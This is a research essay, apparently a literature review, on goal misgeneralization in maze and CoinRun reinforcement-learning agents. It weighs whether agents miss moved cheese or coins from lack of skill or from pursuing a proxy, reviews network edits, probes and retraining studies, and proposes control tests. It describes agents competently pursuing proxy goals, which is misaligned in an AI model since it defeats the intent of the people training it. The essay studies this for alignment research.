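Later studies have not overturned these findings, and they help explain why the mouse ignores distant cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked at the last convolutional layer, where some channels correspond to directions. High activity in channel 73, for example, generally means "go right". In 25×25 mazes, the post examined decision squares where this channel was highly active. When the cheese was in the training region, the way to it was to the right in 98% of cases, and the mouse chose correctly every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%.

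So by this stage of the network, the direction signal often already points to the corner, and the later layers act on it as they did in training. The failure therefore occurs somewhere between registering the cheese and choosing a direction, but this evidence doesn't show whether it is a failure of skill or of goal. A faulty calculation of the way to the cheese would look the same in this channel as a correct calculation of the way to the corner. The figures cover only squares where the channel was highly active, so they are not overall error rates.

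The same post tested the mouse with the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15×15 mazes. The mouse found it in 40% of 1,000 mazes, and in 52% when the experimenter set the "go up" channel to zero. Reaching cheese in that corner seldom requires going up, so a mouse that went up less would probably find it more often even if it ignored the cheese. The increase therefore doesn't establish that a habit of going up had kept the mouse from cheese it could otherwise have reached. In some of the original 40%, the mouse may also have reached the cheese without a detour, because the route to the top right can pass through the bottom-right corner. In 25×25 mazes, success with the cheese in that corner was "extremely low".

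*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the network in mazes without walls, where finding a route is trivial. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when the mouse was close to it, but had almost no effect from far away. The study also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the network's activations whether the maze contained cheese. In most layers the probes were perfectly accurate, wherever the mouse and the cheese were.

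These results weaken two explanations for the 5×5 mouse's failures. The network registers distant cheese, so the problem is not a failure to detect it. The mouse still doesn't respond to that cheese when the walls are removed, so difficult corridors are not the whole reason. But a network trained with cheese in a small region may never have learned to turn a distant cheese signal into a direction.

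*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports similar success with probes on a separately trained maze network of a different design. In most of the main layers, the probes distinguished mazes with cheese on one particular square from mazes with no cheese about 99% of the time. This supports the view that maze networks readily register cheese, but provides little evidence about whether they can steer to it.

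### The other fourteen networks

Turner repeated the cheese vector test on the other networks and found that it worked on those that ever went out of their way for cheese. In one maze, adding the vector made the 6×6 network seek cheese more, so the failure of that edit in the 5×5 network may be peculiar to that network.

Mini and colleagues also repeated the distance analysis on the thirteen networks from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. Every network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent: it disappeared in three networks and was slightly reversed in the 14×14 network.

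Mini and colleagues left out the two networks with the smallest training regions because they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. According to Turner, the 2×2 network rarely moved towards the cheese, and the 1×1 network never detoured to reach it. He concludes that the cheese does not affect the 1×1 network's decisions, because it was never relevant to those decisions in training.

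The usual interpretation concerns the 1×1 network, which was trained with the cheese always in the corner. This network does not show the 5×5 network's ability to steer to other squares. The fifteen networks differ in where the cheese appeared in training, and clear cheese-seeking begins with the 3×3 region. The simplest explanation is that networks learn to steer by the cheese when training requires it. This favors the view that learning to reach the corner does not also teach a network to reach the cheese.

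The mouse's behavior doesn't settle whether it can steer to the cheese, because a mouse that could but gave the cheese no weight would behave the same way. The retargeting results are for the 5×5 network, and the same edits might not be possible in the 1×1 network, which may have no channels that track cheese. The top-right vector suggests a better test. The top-right square appears at a different place in the picture depending on the maze's size, so the 1×1 network must somehow work out where to go. If researchers could change the internal signal for that location and send the mouse to a square on the left, they would show that the network's navigation works for other destinations. The network would still have to learn to connect the cheese with a destination, but that might take little training.

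### Why the result does not carry over to CoinRun

The original CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so its training was more like that of the 1×1 mouse than that of the 5×5 mouse. The 5×5 mouse's successes are therefore a poor guide to what the CoinRun agent could do.

The games also differ in ways that affect retargeting. The mouse's network receives a picture of the whole maze from a fixed viewpoint, so each position in a channel always corresponds to the same part of the maze. In CoinRun, the picture moves with the character, and an agent that only moves right may have no destination signal to edit.

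The mechanism can differ even in another maze game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied a smaller network trained on Heist. In this game, which Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests, the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Some channels in the network's first layer responded to one kind of object, but in later layers the same channels responded to all the objects at different strengths. In a test maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time.

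The Heist agent could clearly be redirected, but it had practised reaching the keys in training, because they open the locks on the way to the gem. The CoinRun agent had not practised reaching moved coins. A comparable test for CoinRun would copy the activations produced by a coin on a ledge into a run on the same scene without the coin, and check whether the character jumps for the ledge.

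## How often agents reach a moved coin, and what retraining changes

For CoinRun, most of the evidence about ability comes from counting how often a trained agent collects a moved coin, and how much that count rises when training includes moved coins. The raw count is misleading because the character has to pass the coin's position to reach the end of the level, so an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. The count means little without a blind baseline, which is how often such an agent reaches the coin by accident.

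### Coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would collect the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even their agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level showed less goal misgeneralization than expected from this estimate. They report the difference without explaining it.

A visible coin may attract the agent slightly. But a run counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so

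share of goal misgeneralization = 1 − share of coins collected − share of runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck first.

The rate therefore falls if the agent collects more coins, but also if it dies more often. Suppose a blind policy collects the coin on 50% of levels and dies on 5%, which gives a rate of 45%. An agent that also collects 50% but dies on 10% has a rate of 40%, even if it doesn't respond to the coin.

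The published capability failures cannot show which explanation is right, because Langosco and colleagues counted them on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. The counts measure how reliably the agent reaches the proxy target on ordinary levels, but not how often it dies when the coin is elsewhere, or how often it would succeed if it tried to reach a coin on a ledge.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had done, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. A simple agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected the coin on 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is only weak evidence that it had partly learned to go for coins.

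The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise if both agents played 50,000 levels. With success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ levels, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which comes to 0.31 percentage points. The observed difference is almost 12 times as large. Armstrong and colleagues do not give the number of levels for the random agent, but the difference would fall within two standard errors only if that number was below about 750. The calculation covers luck in the choice of levels and ignores variation between training runs. Another agent trained from a different random seed might have scored somewhat higher or lower.

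Better survival can explain the difference without any attraction to the coin. An agent collects the coin with probability s × h, where s is the probability that it gets as far as the coin and h is the probability that it touches the coin once there. If h is the same for both agents, the trained agent only has to get as far as the coin 6.5% more often, for example on 85.2% of levels instead of 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this explanation, since the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

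200 million steps of practice probably improve survival by much more than that. If the random agent gets as far as the coin on 70% of levels and the trained agent on 95%, then the random agent touches 79% of the coins it passes and the trained agent only 62%. This could happen if the random agent jumps more often and so hits more coins in the air. The 3.63 points may therefore combine a gain from surviving longer with a loss from taking a different path, so we cannot read them as the effect of seeing the coin.

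A cleaner baseline is the same trained agent on levels where the coin is invisible. It has the same survival skills and jumping habits, so a difference in score must come from seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues made this comparison and found nearly identical rewards. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes per condition, for a total of 10,000 episodes in each. At that sample size, random variation in the levels gives the difference a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points, so an effect of several points should have been noticeable, though they could have missed a smaller one.

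Their training differed from that of Langosco and colleagues, so this result does not explain why the earlier agent did better than its baseline. The absolute percentages are also hard to compare between teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from the earlier ones, and that a member of the earlier team confirmed using a different baseline.

### Two revealing runs

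In one run that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the standard agent misses the coin and reaches the wall at the right-hand end. The agent keeps jumping there, even though the coin is close enough behind it to be visible on the screen. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the agent is not simply short of time.

This is strong evidence that the agent was not aiming for the coin, but weaker evidence about whether it could have turned back. An agent that Armstrong and colleagues had retrained went back and collected the coin from the same position, so we know it was within reach.

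In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from a group of monsters, and reached neither the coin nor the end. The retrained agent jumped straight to the coin, even though the monsters were close. Touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent heading for the coin only has to touch it before the monsters catch the agent, while an agent heading for the end of the level has to get past them alive. Even a familiar obstacle can therefore call for a different move when the target changes, which is a problem for the premise that both targets need the same skills.

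### Training from scratch with moved coins

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

Two percent of 100,000 training levels is 2,000. If episodes on these levels are about as long as the others, the agent spends roughly 4 million of its 200 million steps on them, which is a fair amount of practice for a small share of the levels.

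The result shows that this kind of network can learn to collect moved coins fairly easily while it learns the rest of the game. But the improved agents were new networks, so we can't conclude that the original network could already do so. Practice with moved coins should help whether the original network lacked the ability to reach them or had it but pursued a different target.

The experiment suggests that the missing skill, steering by a coin, takes less practice to learn than jumping and dodging, because 2% of the training was enough. But a fully trained agent may not learn it as fast. An agent that has learned to run right seldom tries turning back, so it may take a long time to discover that this can earn a reward.

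### From nearby targets to distant ones

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of unusual levels. Agents they trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

The coin's position varied only over a narrow range in training, but this variation was probably not rare. The positions were spaced at intervals of 10% of the level's length, which would put the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through. If each position was equally common, the coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels.

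This is good evidence that skill at reaching a coin in one part of a level carries over to other parts. It gives some support to the view that navigation skill is general. However, the original agent may never have acquired the skill that carried over.

Maze agents generalized less readily from nearby targets. When Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the cheese region from 1 to 16, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found it somewhat surprising that agents still headed for the corner when it was no longer a perfect proxy.

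The difference between the games may come from what the agent sees. CoinRun's view moves with the agent, so a coin just ahead looks much the same early in a level as it does near the end. The maze's view is fixed, so cheese on the left appears where it never did in training. Training with cheese only in a small region near the corner also gives the mouse little practice at turning off early, because it can start by heading for the corner and turn off only towards the end of its trip.

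### Rare levels that separate the goal from the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how common distinguishing levels have to be in training. In these levels, an agent can get less true reward by pursuing the proxy. They built three simplified maze games and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%. They also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels.

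In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a 13×13 maze and occasionally elsewhere. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese and a dish usually share a randomly chosen square, but in the distinguishing levels they are on different squares. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first cannot then get the cheese. In a version of *Keys and Chests*, the usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

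In these games, the mouse's network receives separate grids of zeros and ones for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, rather than a shrunken picture, so the cheese can never disappear from its input. The cheese's size therefore cannot explain why a mouse ignores it.

Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, needed quite different shares of distinguishing levels in different games:

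| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that largely prevented the failure | Approximate steps on those levels |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, from Langosco and colleagues | 2%, the smallest share they tried | 4 million of 200 million |
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 20 million of 200 million |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | 2 million of 200 million |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | 40 million of 400 million |

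In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse could spend about 2 million steps (1% of its training) on levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner and still tend to go to the corner. The success with 2% in CoinRun therefore does not hold in general.

The games differ in too many ways for the shares alone to measure a missing skill. Skill could explain the difference between the two cheese games. A mouse in the dish game already has to steer to an object in any part of the maze, so it only needs to learn which object to choose. A mouse in the corner game may also have to learn to steer by the cheese, which could be why it needs more examples. But Keys and Chests also needed about 10%, although its agents constantly practise steering to objects.

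The share can also depend heavily on something other than navigation. In the main version of the dish game, six identical grids marked the position of the dish, while only one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training became fairly resistant to the failure at small values of α. The extra grids had made ordinary training much more likely to fail without making the mazes or routes harder, so the additional failures must have come from which object the network learned to follow.

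### What the proxy score measures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered whether the mice did badly because they had lost their skill. They measured the mice's performance on ordinary levels and how often the mice reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels. Both scores were generally high where the score for cheese was low, so they conclude that the mice were still capable enough to pursue the proxy goal.

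That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns only the proxy. One of their tests comes closer to measuring whether a mouse can reach moved cheese. They took a trained mouse, kept the walls and its starting square fixed, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Mice trained with more distinguishing levels or better methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, though some still failed at isolated ones. A mouse that reaches the cheese in most positions clearly responds to it, so its isolated failures seem more likely to come from a gap in skill than from indifference to cheese.

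### Making rare levels more common

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that search for high-regret levels, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. Prioritized level replay stores these levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes altered copies of them, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square.

These methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels in the agent's training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them prevented the failure when such levels made up only 1% of the original mixture. The strongest combination, which used ACCEL and calculated each level's best possible score exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

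When the methods could not calculate the highest possible score on a level exactly, they had to estimate it from the best score any agent had achieved there so far in training. This worked badly in Keys and Chests because agents rarely got a high score on distinguishing levels by luck, so the record of past scores often did not show that a high score was possible. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

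In a further test, the distinguishing levels put the cheese only in a limited region around the corner, but the regret-based methods still sometimes produced mice that could reach cheese anywhere. As with Shah and colleagues' coins, enough practice with nearby targets can lead to a broader skill.

All these agents were trained from scratch, so the closest thing to retraining was an experiment with longer training in the dish game. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, mice given ordinary training still favored the dish after 200 million steps, but this preference gradually disappeared as training continued. Each additional 100 million steps included about 100,000 on distinguishing levels. With smaller shares of these levels, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

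So a network that pursues the wrong object can learn to pursue the right one after a modest amount of relevant experience. But these mice had already practised going to objects all over the maze, a skill the mouse that always found cheese in the corner may lack.

### Retraining a finished agent

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, then gave it extra training on levels with moved coins. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses no reward from the new levels.

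The agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with pictures from the original training, for which it had reward information. It then produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a high-scoring picture for each and choose between them. After the person chose the coin function, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using that function in place of the real reward.

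Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" version that received no human choice and pursued the average of the two functions. They tested the retrained agent on 50,000 unseen levels.

| Agent | Moved coins collected | Percentage points above the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent moving right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after a human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

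The paper describes the last result, 16.20%, as more than a four-fold improvement over the standard agent's 3.63%. This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If the standard agent collects coins only by accident, its own score is a better baseline than zero, and the ratio has no meaning. The gain of 12.57 percentage points is easier to interpret.

That gain took only 100,000 steps of extra training, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. Better survival probably explains little of it, since the agent had already had so much practice at surviving. Errors in the estimated reward function may have held the score down, so training with the real reward might do better. At face value, the result suggests that an agent that runs past coins needs only a little tuning to start fetching them, which would count as evidence of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

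The retraining result calls for caution. ACE is a proprietary method of Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and one of his co-authors work, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm arrives at its reward functions. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the experiment from the published description. It is also unclear whether the retrained agent started as the same network as the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues say ACE uses the last two pictures and a bar showing the agent's move, whereas Langosco and colleagues' network takes one picture at a time.

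The most important missing comparison is with an agent trained from scratch. Such an agent would probably still play badly after 100,000 steps, but its raw score might not show this, because an agent that has learned only to move right at random already collects the coin on 55.50% of levels. A fair comparison would measure how many more coins each agent collects when it can see them than when they are invisible.

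Even then, a finished agent would have an unfair advantage over an untrained one because it already knows how to jump and dodge. To help separate this general skill from any knowledge of coins, researchers could train a third agent to reach the end of ordinary levels with the coin always invisible, then train all three agents on the same levels with visible, moved coins. If the original agent learned no faster than the third, its only head start would have been its general skill at getting through levels. If it learned much faster, its earlier training with visible coins must have taught it something useful for reaching them elsewhere.

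## What removing the proxy target would show

In the original experiments with the coin and the cheese, the agent could always go to the place where the coin or cheese used to be. If the experimenters removed the corner and left the cheese, a mouse that could reach the cheese might go there instead. This would be a positive control, a test in which success shows that the agent has the ability being tested.

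Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues report a test in which the proxy target is gone and the moved target remains. To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze rather than the proxy target. Nobody appears to have published such a test for either game, though a little-known one may exist.

### Test levels that already lack the corner

Some levels in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues come close to removing the proxy target. In the test levels of Cheese in the Corner, their program makes each square a wall with probability 25%, including the top-left corner, which is the proxy target. The corner is therefore a wall in about a quarter of the levels. In roughly another 5% (0.75 × 0.25²), the corner is open but both squares next to it are walls. In either case, the mouse cannot reach the corner, but it can usually still reach the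 cheese because most of the maze is open.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored each mouse on 256 test levels, so about 76 of these were unplanned removal tests. The main results average over all 256 levels and do not show how the mice did on those 76. Splitting the scores by whether the mouse could reach the corner would take little work. They also trained mice with the cheese always in a random place, and those mice would make a suitable comparison.

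The levels with an open but enclosed corner would be especially useful. Mice trained only with cheese in the corner had seen corners with walls on both neighbouring squares in about one training level in 16, so only the position of the cheese would be new to them. A set of 256 levels contains only about 12 of this kind, but the program can generate more.

The test can reveal an ability to reach the cheese only if the cheese attracts the mouse at least slightly once the corner is gone. In the same paper, the proxy goal gives the mouse 1 point for reaching the corner for the first time. If the mouse cannot get there, every policy scores zero on that goal, including one that avoids the cheese. A mouse that pursued only the corner would therefore have no reason to fetch the cheese, however easily it could. Turner's finding that cheese does not affect the decisions of the 1×1 network suggests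 that this network would fail the test and that we would learn little from the failure.

### Closing off the corner in the original maze

The original mazes have no loops, so a wall on any one square of the route to the corner makes the corner unreachable. If the experimenter puts the wall beyond the decision square, the mouse can still reach the cheese.

If the wall is immediately after the decision square, the mouse may only be able to turn back or enter the branch with the cheese. A mouse that avoids walls and keeps moving would then find the cheese without responding to it. The maze should therefore keep several other branches open. With three two-way forks on the way to the cheese, a mouse that chose at random and never turned back would reach it one time in eight.

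The picture still shows the corner behind the new wall, so the mouse might walk up to the wall and stay there, as close to the corner as it can get. Filling the top-right region with wall would hide the old corner, but some other square would then be the farthest one up and to the right. The mouse has learned to find the corner in mazes of many sizes, so it might treat that square as the corner. The experimenters should record where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese. If it waits at the wall, the corner probably still attracts it.

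A proxy target is easier to remove when it is an object than when it is a place. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenter could remove the dish by setting the grids that mark it to zero. The mouse already goes to objects all over the maze, so removing the dish would show whether the cheese alone can guide it.

An experimenter has to know what the proxy is to remove it. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their yellow-line agents a red line and a green line, nothing in the maze was yellow, so the test removed the proxy if the proxy was the colour yellow. The agents that preferred the green line stayed fully competent, and those that preferred the red line became somewhat less so. But yellow appears in both the red and green colour channels, and each line was still visible in one of them, so this doesn't prove that the agents can find lines by their shape. A blue line on a black background would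 be a better test, because it is invisible in both channels.

### Taking away a direction

An agent that seeks a place can reach it or find the way blocked, but a "move right" rule is never satisfied, because there is always a direction to the right, even when the character is against a wall.

One possible design for CoinRun blocks the level with a barrier too tall to jump, some way before the right-hand end. The coin could lie on a ledge a few steps before the barrier, where the character can run underneath it. It must not lie beside the barrier, because a coin next to a wall at the end of the route would make this an ordinary training level, and an agent that only moves right would collect it. The coin should still be on the screen when the character reaches the barrier, because the network has no memory.

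Another design starts the character at the right-hand end with the coin to its left. This situation arose by accident when Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got stuck at the right-hand wall. Designing levels this way would let researchers repeat it hundreds of times and vary the distance to the coin.

Neither design removes the rightward direction as a target. An agent with a "move right" rule would keep pushing against the barrier or the wall until the episode ended, as its behaviour at the permeable wall suggests. We would learn that the rule controls the agent's moves, but not whether the network could also steer left towards a coin.

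To get around this, researchers could block the moves themselves. Procgen games accept 15 actions, of which three take the CoinRun character to the right: running, jumping right, and moving right and down. Let P(a) be the probability that the network gives to action a, and let P_right be the total for those three. With the three actions blocked, the probability of each remaining action becomes

P′(a) = P(a) / (1 − P_right).

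Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives 0.96 to moving right and 0.01 to moving left. Blocking the move right raises the probability of moving left to 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If that probability is the same whether or not the coin is visible, the coin has no influence on this choice. If it is 0.25 with no visible coin but 0.70 with a coin visible on the left, the network has some tendency to steer towards coins, which the habit of moving right had hidden. Finding no effect would be weaker evidence than finding one, because training put little pressure on the choice between moves that the agent hardly ever made.

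### What four kinds of agent would do

The table gives predictions for four hypotheses about why an agent misses the moved target. The second hypothesis comes from Mini and colleagues, who concluded that seeing the cheese nearby triggers their 5×5 network's pursuit of it.

| Hypothesis | Maze with the corner closed off | CoinRun with a barrier before the end and the coin on a ledge | CoinRun with a start at the right end and the coin to the left |
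|---|---|---|---|
| Able but drawn to the proxy | Reaches the cheese at any distance, if the cheese attracts it at all | Turns back for the coin once it can go no farther | Goes left to the coin, unless being at the end is enough for it |
| Able only near the object | Reaches nearby cheese and misses distant cheese | Collects the coin if the ledge is close to its path or to the barrier | Goes left only if the coin is close |
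| Unable to see the object | Finds the cheese no more often than when it is hidden | Collects the coin no more often than when it is invisible | Collects the coin no more often than when it is invisible |
| Following a directional rule | Ends up against a wall or in a dead end towards the top right | Keeps pressing against the barrier | Keeps pressing against the right-hand wall |

The last two hypotheses predict nearly the same number of successes, so researchers would have to look at the agent's path to distinguish them. An agent that cannot see the coin might still wander once it can't go any farther, but an agent with a directional rule would not. In the maze, the directional hypothesis can only mean a general tendency to move towards the top right.

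### Why a failure would be ambiguous

Closing off the corner or moving the start also makes the level unfamiliar. In Cobbe and colleagues' standard CoinRun, the character starts at the far left, so the agent never had to choose a move at the right-hand end after missing the coin. If the agent stands still in the changed level, the unfamiliar image may have disrupted a skill it would show elsewhere.

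The most important comparison is with an agent trained on random target positions and run on the same levels. For the maze, training on the standard Procgen game produces such an agent. For CoinRun, the agent Shah and colleagues trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level would be a good candidate, because it collects coins anywhere. If it always started on the left in training, a start on the right would be new to it too. If the comparison agent also fails, the altered levels are too hard or too strange to test anything.

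Researchers also need to know how easily an agent could find the object by luck, which they can measure with a random walker. In the 5×5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent that moved at random usually reached an object before the 500-step limit, so counting successes would have shown almost nothing. They used the average number of steps instead, but they point out that this can also mislead, because an agent could solve more than half of its levels in about 4 steps, get stuck in the rest, and end up with an average of 200.

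A stricter time limit avoids both problems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) limited each run to 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. For cheese 20 moves away, this allows 30 moves, so the mouse can explore a dead end five squares deep and come back, but it cannot search the whole maze.

An agent can score lower than the random walker. A mouse that waits at the barrier will find less cheese than one that wanders. One of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour.

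The mazes should also match in size, length of the path to the target and number of forks. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grids given to it as text. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. In the larger grids, it was also less accurate when it was farther from the goal. A mouse that solves fewer closed-off mazes than ordinary ones may therefore just have had longer routes.

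Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the language model, which is expected in a grid where every path works in both directions. But in CoinRun, a character can drop from a ledge that is too high to jump back onto, so researchers must check that the character can reach the coin from the right-hand end.

They should also run the trained agent with the object hidden, as with the invisible coin in CoinRun. A mouse that finds hidden cheese as often as visible cheese is not relying on seeing it, even if it finds the cheese far more often than a random walker would.

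The experimenter needs to check separately whether the barrier itself disrupts the mouse's navigation. They could build a similar wall in a part of the maze the mouse does not need and leave the corner open. If the mouse still walks skilfully to the corner, an unusual wall alone does not disrupt its navigation.

### Measuring ability separately

Other researchers have used similar controls to avoid confusing what a system can do with what it pursues. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully language models use their abilities on a task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task. They used those errors to simulate how tall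 its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. The models took fewer measurements when they were also building, and most built shorter towers than the simulation predicted.

The score compares three average results:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model used all its measured ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

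The removal test reverses this reasoning. Everitt and colleagues measure ability first and use it to judge how hard the model tries. In the maze, the experimenters would remove the main competing attraction in the hope that the mouse then tries for the cheese, and use its success to judge its ability. They can't tell the mouse to fetch the cheese the way they could tell a language model to estimate a height. Everitt and colleagues also make an assumption about motivation, which is that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one.

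Arghal and colleagues ran a kind of removal test with their language model. Some grids had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%. In identical grids without the key, it reached the goal in 75.5%. The key therefore can't explain most of the model's failures, because it failed almost as often without the key. With 100 pairs of runs, the difference of 4.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

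### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers close off the corner in 200 mazes, leave several branches open, and allow paths up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest path to the cheese. All the results below are invented.

| Agent | Mazes in which it reaches the cheese, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Mouse trained with cheese in the corner | 150 |
| Same mouse, cheese hidden | 40 |
| Comparison mouse, trained with cheese in random places | 190 |
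| Random walker | 20 |

The corner-trained mouse succeeds in 75% of the mazes and the random walker in 10%. The standard error of this difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain it. Search habits explain little of it, because the same mouse reaches hidden cheese in only 20% of the mazes. We could conclude that the network, without further training, can steer by cheese in places where it never found cheese in training.

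The comparison mouse fails in 10 mazes, which may simply be hard. The corner-trained mouse fails in 50, including at least 40 where the comparison mouse succeeds. Its failures in those mazes could come from a gap in skill, a weak attraction to the cheese or confusion at the barrier. If the comparison mouse's performance is treated as full ability, the corner-trained mouse scores (150 − 20)/(190 − 20), or about 0.76, on the scale of Everitt and colleagues. Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with ability, so this score does not mean that the mouse has 76% of full ability.

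The result would also apply only to routes like those in the test. If the cheese was never more than 15 moves away, we would not know whether the mouse could reach cheese 40 moves away.

The researchers could then open the barriers and run the same mouse in the same 200 mazes. If it now reached the cheese in only 15 and went to the corner in the rest, there would be at least 135 mazes in which it reached the cheese when the corner was closed off but went to the corner when it was open. The walls between the mouse and the cheese would be the same in both runs, so this would be strong evidence of goal misgeneralization even under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition.

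If the mouse instead reached the hidden cheese in 145 mazes, its 150 successes with visible cheese would show that it searches well, but not that it responds to cheese.

Suppose the corner-trained mouse reaches visible cheese in only 25 mazes, while the comparison mouse still reaches it in 190, so the mazes are clearly solvable. If the corner-trained mouse also walks normally past a barrier in an irrelevant part of the maze, the strangeness of the wall probably doesn't explain its failures. But the mouse might still be unable to steer to the cheese, or it might be able to but not be attracted to it. Testing it in more closed-off mazes would not distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to change the network itself, by editing its internal signals or by briefly training it with the cheese moved.
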